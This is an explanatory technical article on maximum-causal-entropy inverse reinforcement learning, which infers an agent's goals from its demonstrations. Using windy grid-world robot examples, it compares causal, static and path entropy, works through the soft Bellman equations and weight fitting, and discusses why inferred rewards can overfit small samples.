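# Causal entropy in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its effect on overfitting

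## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent, such as a taxi driver, a robot or a pedestrian, is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a numerical reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The reward is often hard to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, which involves trade-offs between following distance, speed, lane changes and many other factors. Both could drive competently but did not believe they could assign numbers to these trade-offs, and it is easier to demonstrate good driving than to do so. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published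 application they know of, in which Google Maps developers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

### States, actions and paths

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, and the probabilities that an action taken in one state leads to another state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

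*Specifications from Demonstrations*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022), uses an eight-by-eight grid. At each step, a robot on the grid tries to move up, down, left or right, but with probability 1/32 the wind pushes it down instead. Some squares are coloured: red for lava, yellow for a charging station, blue for water, and brown for a place to dry off.

A path is one complete sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a path that the observed agent produced. At the start of one demonstration in the thesis, the robot tries to go left, slips down into the water, visits a brown square and then heads downward. The slip matters when interpreting the demonstration because the robot did not choose to enter the water.

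A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Together, the policy and the MDP determine the probability of every path. Each step's probability is the probability that the agent picks the action times the probability that the action leads to the next state, and the path's probability is the product of these over all its steps. Suppose that on some square the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between left and down. It chooses left and moves left with probability 1/2 × 31/32 = 31/64. It chooses left but the wind carries it down with probability 1/2 × 1/32 = 1/64. It chooses down and moves down with probability 1/2.

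### Too many goals fit the same behaviour

A reward assigns a number to each state, or in some versions to a whole path, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. Many authors also discount rewards, so that later ones count for less. An IRL problem consists of an MDP, a set of demonstrations and a class of candidate rewards. The solver has to find a reward that explains the demonstrations, which traditionally means one under which the agent's behaviour is optimal or close to it.

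Many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. If every state has a reward of zero, for example, every policy earns the same total, so a robot that drives into the lava is as optimal as one that drives to the charger. Ng and Russell (2000), who introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated this degeneracy as a key issue, and Rawat and Rust still list it among the field's foundational difficulties a quarter of a century later. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, never changes which policy is best. But Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that other differences between rewards do change the best policy, and may do so only in states that the demonstrations never visited. In that case, the demonstrations can't determine which reward is correct.

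The zero reward fits any behaviour, while at the opposite extreme a reward can fit only the demonstrations. Without wind, each action has one certain result. If the robot then crosses a three-by-three grid from one corner to a charger in the opposite corner, it has six shortest routes. Two demonstrations show two of them. A reward of 1 for those two paths and 0 for every other path makes the demonstrated paths the only optimal ones, and no reward could fit the demonstrations better. But the next day the robot takes one of the other four routes, and the memorised reward gives that trip 0, the same as a path into the lava.

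This is overfitting, which means choosing a goal that fits the observed demonstrations closely but predicts new behaviour badly. Vazquez-Chanlatte also calls this extreme case overfitting, in an example that assumes a deterministic world. On the windy grid, no policy can guarantee one particular path. If a demonstration includes a slip into the water, a robot rewarded for repeating exactly that path can succeed only if the same gust occurs on the same square.

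Assuming that an agent acts optimally causes problems even when the observer has the right reward. Real drivers make mistakes, and a theoretically optimal policy may require superhuman precision and consistency. Optimality also doesn't always determine a single prediction. Under the zero reward, for example, a robot that always goes left and a robot that picks at random are equally optimal but behave very differently. The observer therefore needs a sensible class of goals and a rule that turns each goal into a single probabilistic prediction of the agent's behaviour.

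### Weighted features and pass-or-fail tasks

In one common class of goals the reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as "this square is lava" or "this car is in the middle lane". The observer chooses the features in advance and the weights are the unknown:

reward(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s).

Expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng built their method on that fact. If an imitating policy matches the expert's average for every feature, such as how often it touches lava or uses the middle lane, it earns the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. If the two lists of averages are within a distance ε of each other and the weights are suitably bounded, the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most ε.

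Feature matching requires a prediction to reproduce chosen averages seen in the data. This guards against memorising whole paths, because many paths share the same feature totals, but it does not remove the problem altogether. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that in practice the averages come from a finite sample of behaviour, so they differ from the agent's true averages, and with few demonstrations the gap can be wide.

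The other class of goals is tasks. A task is a set of paths that count as success, and every complete path outside the set fails. In the thesis's main example, the robot must reach a yellow square without touching red, and if it steps in water it must visit a brown square before it recharges. Adding up a score for each square's colour cannot capture the last condition, because whether a yellow square is good depends on whether the robot is still wet. One could add "wet" to the state, but an observer who does not yet know the task does not know which parts of the history to add. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives another reason to prefer tasks: they combine by clear rules. For example, "do this and avoid that" is the set of paths that meet both conditions.

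A small change to the environment can make a weighted reward favour the wrong behaviour, while a task would still rule that behaviour out. The thesis gives an example of a reward learned from red and yellow features, under which the best path avoids lava and reaches a charger. If one charging square is removed from the grid and the weights and discount stay the same, the best path cuts through the lava to another charger, even though the set of acceptable paths has not changed. Tasks also have limits. A yes-or-no criterion cannot directly express "run as fast as possible". Memorisation is also very easy to express as a task, because the set containing only the demonstrated paths is itself a task.

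When matching averages, we can treat a task as a single feature of the whole path that equals 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average of this feature is the agent's probability of success.

### Entropy and the least committed prediction

Matching averages rules out some predictions but can leave more than one. Suppose, in a world without wind, that four routes lead to the charger. Routes A and B stay dry, and routes C and D each cross one water square. The robot crosses water in 20% of the demonstrations. A prediction that gives A a probability of 80% and C 20% matches that average. So does one that gives A and B 40% each and C and D 10% each. The first also implies that the robot never uses B or D, which the water average does not support.

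Entropy makes "strong opinion" measurable. An event with probability p has a surprisal of log₂(1/p) bits, which is also the ideal length of a code for it: rare events get long codes and common ones short codes. The entropy of a distribution is its average surprisal,

H = Σ p log₂(1/p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because each toss takes one yes-or-no answer to report. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Heads conveys little information because it is expected, and tails conveys 3.3 bits but is too rare to raise the average much. A coin with two heads has zero entropy because the result is certain.

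Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, turned this measure into a rule of inference called the maximum-entropy principle. Given partial knowledge, one chooses the highest-entropy distribution consistent with it, because that distribution is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Gleave and Toyer mention a second justification that does not rely on intuitions about bias. If an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the maximum-entropy prediction minimises the expected logarithmic loss, which is the average surprisal of the outcome.

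The prediction that uses only A and C of the four routes has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The even-handed prediction has 1.72 bits, because splitting the probability equally between the two routes of each kind adds one bit. This is the highest entropy possible for any prediction with a 20% chance of water.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the principle to IRL and showed that, in a deterministic world, the probability of a path is proportional to e raised to its total reward. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. The same formula gives the weights. A wet route in the example is a quarter as likely as a dry one, so the weight on water must satisfy e^w = 1/4, which gives w ≈ −1.39. The observer has inferred from a frequency that the robot's goal penalises water by a definite amount but does not rule it out. Mistakes are also now compatible with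 the model, since it assigns poor paths a low probability rather than zero.

### From prediction to inference

Once each candidate goal yields a prediction, Bayes' rule compares the candidates:

P(goal | demonstrations) = P(demonstrations | goal) × P(goal) / P(demonstrations).

The first factor, the likelihood, is the probability of the demonstrations under the prediction for that goal. The second, the prior, is how plausible the goal was before seeing the demonstrations. The denominator is the same for every goal, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference chooses the goal with the largest product of likelihood and prior. A goal that starts out a hundred times less plausible than its rival is therefore chosen over it only if it makes the demonstrations more than a hundred times as probable. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir applied Bayes' rule to rewards and kept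 the whole distribution over them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treated finding the task as a MAP problem and used the maximum-entropy principle to derive the likelihood.

The entropy smooths the predictions and also sets the likelihood of every candidate goal, so it affects which goal is inferred. The choice of which entropy to maximise therefore matters. On the four windless routes, only one entropy is relevant, because the robot's choices fully determine the path. On the windy grid, the path also depends on the wind, and the uncertainty about a choice depends on what the observer already knows.

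The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known, averaged over the values of Y. On the square where the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between left and down, its action has 1 bit of entropy before the move. An observer who then sees the robot land on the left knows that it chose left. If the robot lands below, it chose down with probability 32/33, and otherwise it chose left and the wind pushed it down. Averaged over both cases, about 0.10 bits remain. Extra knowledge never raises entropy on average, and here it removes about nine tenths of it. But the robot did not know where it would land when it chose its action.

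In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) switched to causal entropy for inferring tasks. Causal entropy is the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent had seen up to that point. In a thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte also suggests, as an intuition without a proof, that causal entropy helps reduce overfitting in environments that involve chance. Which entropy should an observer maximise, and does the choice affect how much the inferred goal overfits?

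## How do causal, static and path entropy differ?

Causal entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about each of the robot's actions, given the squares and actions so far. Static entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about the actions, given the full list of squares the robot visited. Path entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about both the squares and the actions before seeing any of them.

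### Conditioning on the past only

Write a path as S₁, A₁, S₂, A₂, …, S_T, A_T. At step t the agent sees state Sₜ and then picks action Aₜ. S and A without subscripts stand for the whole sequences. The probability of the actions *causally conditioned* on the states is

P(A || S) = ∏ₜ P(Aₜ | S₁…Sₜ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁).

The double bar marks the restriction that the factor for step t contains no state later than Sₜ. The ordinary conditional probability, P(A | S), is the same product with the entire state sequence S₁…S_T in every factor. Causal entropy is the expected negative logarithm of the causally conditioned probability, which splits into one term per step:

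H(A || S) = E[−log P(A || S)] = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁…Sₜ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁).

If the policy depends only on the current state, each term reduces to H(Aₜ | Sₜ), the policy's entropy averaged over the states the agent may be in at step t. A robot that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin at each of ten steps therefore has a causal entropy of 10 bits, regardless of how strong the wind is. Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that the total ranges from zero, for a policy that never randomises, to T times the logarithm of the number of actions, for a policy that picks uniformly.

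That upper limit grows with the number of steps, so the entropy needs adjusting when paths have no fixed end. Gleave and Toyer discount the terms, so later actions count for less. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) takes the average per step instead. The thesis keeps the total finite by relying on episodes that end by themselves, for example when a battery runs flat.

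### Where the idea came from

Causal conditioning comes from communication theory. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace its origins to Hans Marko, who began studying two-way communication in the 1960s. James Massey gave directed information its present definition in 1990 while working on channels with feedback, where the sender learns what has arrived so far before choosing the next symbol. Gerhard Kramer developed the double-bar notation in *Directed Information for Channels with Feedback* (1998).

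The directed information from a sequence X to a sequence Y is the amount by which watching X unfold reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y || X).

The more familiar mutual information has H(Y | X) as its last term. It is the same in both directions, whereas directed information usually is not. In *On Directed Information and Gambling*, Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2008) considered a bettor who receives side information, such as tips, during a series of horse races. The directed information from the tips to the results, divided by the number of races, is how much the tips can raise the growth rate of the bettor's wealth. Mutual information would also count tips that arrive after a race, when it is too late to bet on it.

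An agent in a random environment is in the bettor's position because it learns where an action leads only after taking it. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) applied the theory to predicting behaviour by treating the actions as the sequence to predict and the states as side information that arrives step by step. The paper contrasted this with conditional random fields, a standard tool for tasks such as labelling the words of a sentence. A conditional random field uses the whole sequence of side information to predict every label. That is reasonable when the full sentence is available from the start, but the robot can't know in advance whether the wind will blow.

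### Describing actions live and with hindsight

Surprisal is also an ideal code length, so each entropy is the average length of a message. Vazquez-Chanlatte interprets causal entropy as the message length needed to describe events as they happen, and static entropy as the length needed to describe them with hindsight. In the thesis's example of a race, a live commentator has to report the runners' positions knowing only the earlier ones. Someone who already knows the later positions needs to report only when the order changed, and the later positions also narrow down when that happened.

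Each entropy is the average length of the message the robot needs to report its actions to a friend. It is the causal entropy if the friend watches live and must receive each action before the next square appears, and the static entropy if the friend already has the full list of squares. If the friend has seen nothing, the message must also include the squares, and its average length is the path entropy.

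### Two identities

The exact gaps between the three follow from two ways of splitting the probability of a path. To keep the formulas short, let the start state be fixed. (If it is random, its entropy simply adds to the path entropy.)

The first split follows the order of events. At each step the agent picks an action and the environment then picks the next state, so

P(S, A) = P(A || S) × ∏ₜ P(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁).

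Taking the expected negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

H(S, A) = H(A || S) + Σₜ H(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁).

**Path entropy equals causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions**. Gleave and Toyer give this identity and call path entropy's dependence on the transitions unwanted. The agent cannot change how random the wind is on a given square, but it can choose how often to visit windy squares. A later section shows how this distorts predictions that maximise path entropy.

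The second split deals with all the states first and then the actions given the states: H(S, A) = H(S) + H(A | S). Setting the two expressions for H(S, A) equal and rearranging gives

H(A | S) = H(A || S) − [H(S) − Σₜ H(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁)].

The bracketed term is how much knowing the robot's preceding action at each step reduces the observer's uncertainty about the states. This reduction is called the directed information from the actions to the later states. So **static entropy equals causal entropy minus the directed information from actions to later states**.

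This is a form of what Tsur and colleagues call the law of information conservation, which they credit to Massey. The mutual information between states and actions is the sum of the information that flows from states to actions, because the agent observes its state before acting, and the information that flows from actions to later states, because actions affect which states follow. Causal entropy is the total uncertainty of the actions, H(A), minus only the first part. Static entropy subtracts both parts, so it treats the consequences of a choice as information the agent had when choosing.

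Neither the transition entropy nor the directed information can be negative, so the order is always the same:

H(A | S) ≤ H(A || S) ≤ H(S, A).

### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes a single choice, 0 or 1, by tossing a fair coin. The next and final state matches the choice with probability 1 − e and takes the other value with probability e.

The causal entropy is 1 bit for every e, because the agent tosses its coin before any slip can occur. The transition entropy is the entropy of the slip,

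h(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e)).

The next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever e is, so its own entropy is 1 bit, and the directed information from the choice to the state is 1 − h(e). The identities then give a static entropy of 1 − (1 − h(e)) = h(e) and a path entropy of 1 + h(e). All figures are in bits:

| Slip probability e | Transition entropy | Directed information | Static entropy | Causal entropy | Path entropy |
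|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.811 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 1 | 1.811 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Without slips, an observer who sees the next state knows exactly what the agent chose. At e = 1/4, an observer who sees the state 1 can be only 75% confident that the agent chose 1. At e = 1/2, the environment is as random as it can be and the next state gives no information about the choice, so static entropy equals causal entropy. Path entropy equals causal entropy at the other extreme, when the environment is not random at all.

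The windy grid is only slightly random, so path entropy stays close to causal entropy there. On the square where the robot tosses its coin, path entropy is about 1.10 bits and causal entropy is 1 bit.

### Which entropy the literature means

Some authors use "static", "conditional" or plain "entropy" loosely, and one such passage is directly relevant to the claim about overfitting. Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis analyses a special case in which maximising causal entropy and maximising entropy are equivalent. This case requires causal entropy and static entropy to be approximately equal, and the thesis gives deterministic systems as an example. The first row of the table is a counterexample, because the system is deterministic but the two entropies are 1 bit and 0 bits.

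The thesis justifies the condition by noting that in a deterministic system the action already determines the next state, so the agent learns nothing new from seeing it. This is true, but it shows that causal entropy equals path entropy, which is not the equality the thesis claims. If seeing the states gives the agent no information beyond its own past actions, causal entropy is the entropy of the action sequence, H(A). If the actions also determine every state, describing the actions describes the whole path, so path entropy is H(A) too. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) confirms that, with deterministic transitions, the causal-entropy method of 2010 is identical to the maximum-entropy method of 2008, which assigns probabilities to whole paths.

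Static entropy can be above zero even in a deterministic system, because different actions can have the same result. Suppose that there is no wind and that the robot stays where it is if it pushes against an edge. It starts in the top left corner of the grid and makes one move, choosing up, down, left or right with equal probability. Causal entropy and path entropy are both 2 bits. Static entropy is half a bit, because half the time the robot stays where it is, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty between up and left, and the rest of the time its next square shows which action it took.

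The corner example also shows why maximising static entropy would be a poor choice. With no other information about the robot, an observer who did so would predict that it always pushes against an edge, up or left with equal probability, because only those actions remain uncertain in hindsight. This prediction raises static entropy to 1 bit and lowers causal entropy from 2 bits to 1, but it rules out half of the robot's options without evidence.

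*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa et al., 2018), a widely used survey, contains a similar slip. It says that standard maximum-entropy IRL implicitly uses the conditional entropy of actions given states, which is static entropy. But the formula it gives for the standard method maximises the entropy of whole trajectories, which is path entropy. Its criticism of the standard method also fits path entropy, because it says that causal entropy removes a "bonus entropy" due to the randomness of the environment. This bonus is the transition entropy, which is part of path entropy but not of static entropy.

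The mix-up may go back to Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 paper, which describes the earlier method in stochastic environments as a conditional model that sums over the unknown future states. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) likewise contrasts causal entropy with an unqualified "entropy" that involves future states. Other work is more explicit. Gleave and Toyer set out all three quantities separately, and *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) describes causal entropy as a replacement for maximum entropy over paths, which works in deterministic MDPs but not in stochastic ones.

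The thesis suggests that overfitting eases in domains where causal entropy differs from static entropy. This makes sense if "static entropy" means path entropy, because path entropy differs from causal entropy exactly when transitions are random, and the thesis explains its suggestion using stochastic domains, where actions can be risky. Taken literally, the suggestion would also apply to most deterministic grids, where most actions can be inferred from the squares visited. Later sections therefore compare the causal model, which comes from maximising causal entropy, with the path model, which comes from maximising path entropy.

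## How does maximising causal entropy predict actions?

The causal model predicts the robot's behaviour with the policy that has the highest causal entropy among those that reproduce the observed feature averages. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) describes the general problem as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. Here the unknown process is the robot's policy and the known one is its environment, including the wind.

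Ziebart and colleagues posed the problem in 2010 as follows:

maximise H(A || S) over all policies P(Aₜ | S₁…Sₜ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁),

subject to E[F] = F̃.

F is the list of feature totals along a path, E[F] is its average under the predicted policy, and F̃ is its average in the demonstrations. The transition probabilities stay fixed, so the observer can't explain frequent trips into the water by assuming a stronger wind. If the features add up over the steps and the environment is an MDP, the predicted policy depends only on the current state and the step number, and we can write it as π(a | s).

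### From averages to soft values

The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn each constraint into a penalty. Feature k gets a multiplier θₖ, and the objective becomes the Lagrangian

H(A || S) + Σₖ θₖ (E[Fₖ] − F̃ₖ).

The observed averages are constants, so for fixed multipliers the best policy maximises its causal entropy plus the expected total of r(s, a) = Σₖ θₖ fₖ(s, a). This r has the form of a reward that weights each feature by its multiplier, although the original problem contained no reward.

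Causal entropy has one term per step, so we can find the policy by working backwards from the last step. In state s at the last step, the policy has to maximise

Σₐ π(a | s) [r(s, a) − log π(a | s)].

(Logarithms are natural from here on, so entropy is in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) Setting the derivatives to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, shows that the bracket must have the same value, V(s), for every action. Then log π(a | s) = r(s, a) − V(s), and the probabilities sum to 1 only if V(s) = log Σₐ exp r(s, a). The maximum is the bracket's average over actions, so it also equals V(s).

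One step earlier, an action brings its immediate reward and then leads to a state worth V. The problem has the same form as before, with r(s, a) replaced by the reward plus the expected value of the next state. Repeating this back to the first step gives the soft Bellman equations:

log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

V is the soft value of a state and Q is the soft value of taking a particular action there. After the last step, V is zero.

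Solving for the multipliers also solves the original problem if at least one policy reproduces the observed averages while giving every action a positive probability. Ziebart and colleagues call the original problem convex, whereas Gleave and Toyer warn that it is not convex in general. Both are right, because they use different variables. Ziebart and colleagues use P(A || S), the probability of a whole sequence of actions, and the feature averages are linear in it. Gleave and Toyer use the separate action probabilities at each step, and the feature averages involve products of these.

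### Choices and chance

The equations combine the values of the robot's options by log-sum-exp and average over the wind's possible results. Suppose two neighbouring squares have soft values of 2 and 0. If the robot can choose between them with no penalty for moving, its soft value is log(e² + e⁰) ≈ 2.13. It picks the better square with probability 0.88, which gives an average value of 1.76, and the remaining 0.37 is the entropy of its choice. If the wind picks a square with equal probability, the soft value is the average, 1, because causal entropy has no term for the wind's randomness.

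The soft value also rises with the number of good options ahead. Suppose there is no wind and three equally good routes lead to the charger. Going left leads to a junction where two of them split, and going right leads to the third. The soft value of left is then log 2 higher than that of right, so the model gives left a probability of 2/3 and each route 1/3. A later section compares this with models that divide probability at each junction without accounting for the routes beyond it.

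As rewards grow, these equations turn into ordinary value iteration, the standard method for computing optimal behaviour, which uses V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a). For n actions and a scale factor k,

max Q ≤ (1/k) log Σₐ exp(k Q(s, a)) ≤ max Q + (log n)/k.

For action values of 2 and 0, the middle expression is 2.13 at k = 1 and within a billionth of 2 at k = 10. Over T steps, the soft value divided by k differs from the ordinary optimal value by at most T(log n)/k. As k approaches zero, the policy approaches a uniformly random choice. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) proves that the expected reward the agent actually collects rises with k.

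The size of the weights therefore matters, as well as their ratios. Doubling every reward makes the soft policy favour high-value actions more strongly, so an observer cannot tell larger rewards from a lower level of randomness. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that both fields resolve this by fixing the level of randomness at 1 and measuring rewards in those units.

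### Behaviour with no last step

The backward calculation starts from the last step. If paths have no end but later rewards count for less, one can instead start from any guess and apply the equations repeatedly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, 22 rounds cut that error to a tenth or less.

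Without discounting, the soft value can be infinite even when the ordinary optimal value is finite. Suppose a robot can stop for a reward of 0 or make either of two moves, each of which has a reward of −0.5 and leaves it where it was. The best plan is to stop at once. But choosing evenly between the two moves adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of entropy each time, which outweighs the lost reward, so the soft value keeps growing as the robot keeps moving. If each move has a reward of −1 instead, the soft value is finite, about 1.33. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* proves that the equations can also fail in this way when some actions amplify later rewards instead of discounting them.

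The recent paper *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* extends the method to large populations that act indefinitely. In a mean-field game, each agent responds to the distribution of the whole population over the states, and no single agent can shift that distribution. The predicted policy must match the experts' long-run feature averages and keep the observed population distribution stable. To make repeated application of the soft Bellman equations converge, the method assumes that every action in every state shares some minimum probability of leading to the same set of next states. It subtracts this shared part from the transition probabilities, so the remainder sums to less than 1 and acts like a discount. In simulations of spreading malware and of consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the experts'. The theory assumes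 the experts' long-run averages are known, so it doesn't establish how the method behaves when an observer has to estimate them from a few demonstrations.

### Fitting the weights

The soft Bellman equations give a prediction for any weights. To find the weights that match the demonstrations, the algorithm starts with a guess and repeats three steps:

1. **Backward pass.** Compute Q, V and π from the last step to the first.
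2. **Forward pass.** Starting from the initial state, use π and the transition probabilities to compute the chance of each state and action at each step, and add up the expected features.
3. **Weight update.** Replace θ by θ + α(F̃ − E[F]), where α is a small step size.

If the robot touches water more often in the prediction than in the demonstrations, the update lowers the weight on water. The next backward pass makes actions that lead to water less likely.

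For example, in one square the robot chooses between going left and going down, and there is water below. Going left keeps it dry with probability 31/32, but otherwise the wind pushes it into the water. Going down always puts it in the water. The only feature is 1 if the robot ends up in the water and 0 otherwise. The robot makes this choice in four demonstrations and ends up in the water in one, so the feature's observed average is 0.25.

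The weight starts at w = 0. The backward pass gives both actions a soft value of 0, so each has probability 1/2. The forward pass gives an expected water average of 1/2 × 1/32 + 1/2 × 1 ≈ 0.516. With a step size of 1, the new weight is 0 + (0.25 − 0.516) = −0.266. In the next backward pass, Q(left) = w/32 ≈ −0.008 and Q(down) = w = −0.266, which raises the probability of left to 0.564 and lowers the expected water average to 0.454. Further updates bring the weight to −1.27. The robot then goes left with probability 24/31 and down with probability 7/31, and the expected water average is exactly 0.25.

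The dual problem of finding the best multipliers is convex, so with suitable step sizes the updates reach the best weights from any starting guess. The same updates increase the likelihood of the demonstrations, although matching features and maximising likelihood can differ on small samples, as a later section explains. Repeated planning takes most of the computation. *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) uses the example of ships sailing to a port on a 100 by 100 grid. The ships can move in four directions, so every update has to cover 40,000 combinations of state and action.

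Heim also writes that the learned policy should treat all actions equally in states that never appear in the demonstrations. Under the equations, this is true only if the actions there have equal soft values. A robot that learned a negative weight for water from demonstrations near one pond will also avoid a pond that no demonstration came near. Applying learned weights to new states lets the method generalise, but it also means that a badly estimated weight can distort predictions far from the data.

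Ziebart and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated helicopter. They generated five imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long, by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. An earlier method, maximum margin planning, performed poorly because no candidate cost function has an optimal flight with the same features as the noisy demonstrations. The causal model matched the demonstrations' average performance, as it was designed to. A controller that was optimal for the costs the model inferred did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs, and often better. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) also applies the method to more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving.

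### The same equations in economics

Economists had already derived the same equations from different assumptions. In a dynamic discrete choice model, each action has a reward that the observer can model plus a "shock" that only the agent sees, such as a passing mood. The agent always takes the action with the highest total value. Its behaviour looks random only because the observer cannot see the shocks.

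If the shocks are independent across actions and over time and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail, then the probability of each action is proportional to exp Q(s, a). The expected value of the best option is the log-sum-exp of Q(s, a) over the actions, up to a constant. In the water example, the soft value of left is 1.23 higher than that of down. The robot goes down when the shock for down exceeds the shock for left by more than 1.23, which happens with probability 7/31, as before.

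Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) that causal-entropy IRL is equivalent to the nested fixed point algorithm when the reward is a weighted sum of features. John Rust developed that algorithm for discrete choice models in the 1980s. Rawat and Rust call the two approaches "nearly isomorphic".

The entropy term means different things in the two models. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should value randomness for its own sake. In the economic model, the term is the average shock of the chosen action, which is positive because agents tend to pick actions with favourable shocks. Both readings predict the same behaviour, but the economic one makes it clear that shocks are assumed to be independent over time. If a robot has a lasting dislike of one corridor that the features leave out, this assumption fails,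 and the causal model will wrongly treat a stable preference as repeated chance.

### The worst-case guarantee

The first section's argument about an adversary also applies to causal entropy, and it does not depend on how the robot makes decisions. The observer announces a prediction. The adversary then considers the policies that match the observed feature averages and picks the one whose actions have the highest average surprisal, or log loss, under that prediction. Ziebart and colleagues proved that maximising causal entropy gives the lowest possible loss in this worst case. Their theorem assumes that the transition probabilities are known, that states appear one at a time, and that each prediction uses only what has already appeared. They note that maximising path or static entropy does not guarantee this lowest worst-case loss.

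Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a short proof for ordinary entropy, and the same idea works for causal entropy. Under the causal model, the surprisal of an action is V(s) − Q(s, a). Add these up along a path. Each Q includes the *expected* soft value of the next state, and the next surprisal includes the soft value of the state the robot *actually* reaches. On average the two cancel, because the adversary controls the robot but not the wind. This leaves

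expected log loss = V(start) − Σₖ θₖ F̃ₖ.

The loss is therefore the same for every policy the adversary can pick. One of these is the causal model's own policy, so the loss equals that policy's causal entropy. If the observer announces any other prediction, the adversary can pick the causal model's policy as the truth. Average surprisal is lowest when the prediction equals the truth, so the observer's loss would then be at least that entropy, and no other prediction can have a lower worst-case loss.

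For the four windless routes in the first section, the even-handed prediction has a loss of 1.72 bits whether the robot uses all four routes or only A and C, as long as it crosses water 20% of the time. Predicting that the robot uses only A and C gives a lower loss if that is right, but an infinite loss if the robot ever uses B. Grünwald and Dawid caution that worst-case reasoning has its own problems. A real robot does not choose its routes to make predictions fail, so the safest prediction may be needlessly vague.

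### Why the inferred goal can still overfit

The guarantee covers only policies with the observed feature averages, and a small sample can get those averages wrong. The formula for the loss shows how much this costs. If the robot's true averages are F* instead of F̃, the expected loss changes by

Σₖ θₖ (F̃ₖ − F*ₖ).

Each error in an average is multiplied by the corresponding weight. In the water example, suppose the robot's true rate of getting wet is 0.35 rather than the observed 0.25. With a weight of −1.27, the expected loss is 0.13 nats higher than the guaranteed value.

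Small samples can also produce extreme weights. A robot on the same square that goes down one time in ten has a 58% chance of staying dry in all four demonstrations. If it does, the observed water average is 0, but even a robot that always goes left gets wet 1/32 of the time. No policy can match that average, so every update lowers the water weight further, and the maximum-entropy prediction approaches certainty that the robot never goes down.

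A common remedy is to match the averages only approximately. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Chen and Ziebart, 2013) shows that allowing this slack is equivalent to penalising large weights. If the predicted water average may differ from the observed one by up to 0.1, the weight in this example stops at about −2.65 and the model gives "down" a probability of 7%. The slack causes this change, since the model was already maximising causal entropy without it.

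Chen and Ziebart warn that matching too many features overfits when data are limited, while matching too few predicts poorly. Maximising entropy spreads probability only over behaviour that the feature constraints allow. In the earlier three-by-three grid, the robot demonstrated two of the six shortest routes to the charger. If the only feature is whether it takes a shortest route, the causal model gives each of the six a probability of 1/6. If every route has its own feature, matching the averages forces a probability of 1/2 on each demonstrated route and 0 on the other four, so maximising entropy has no effect.

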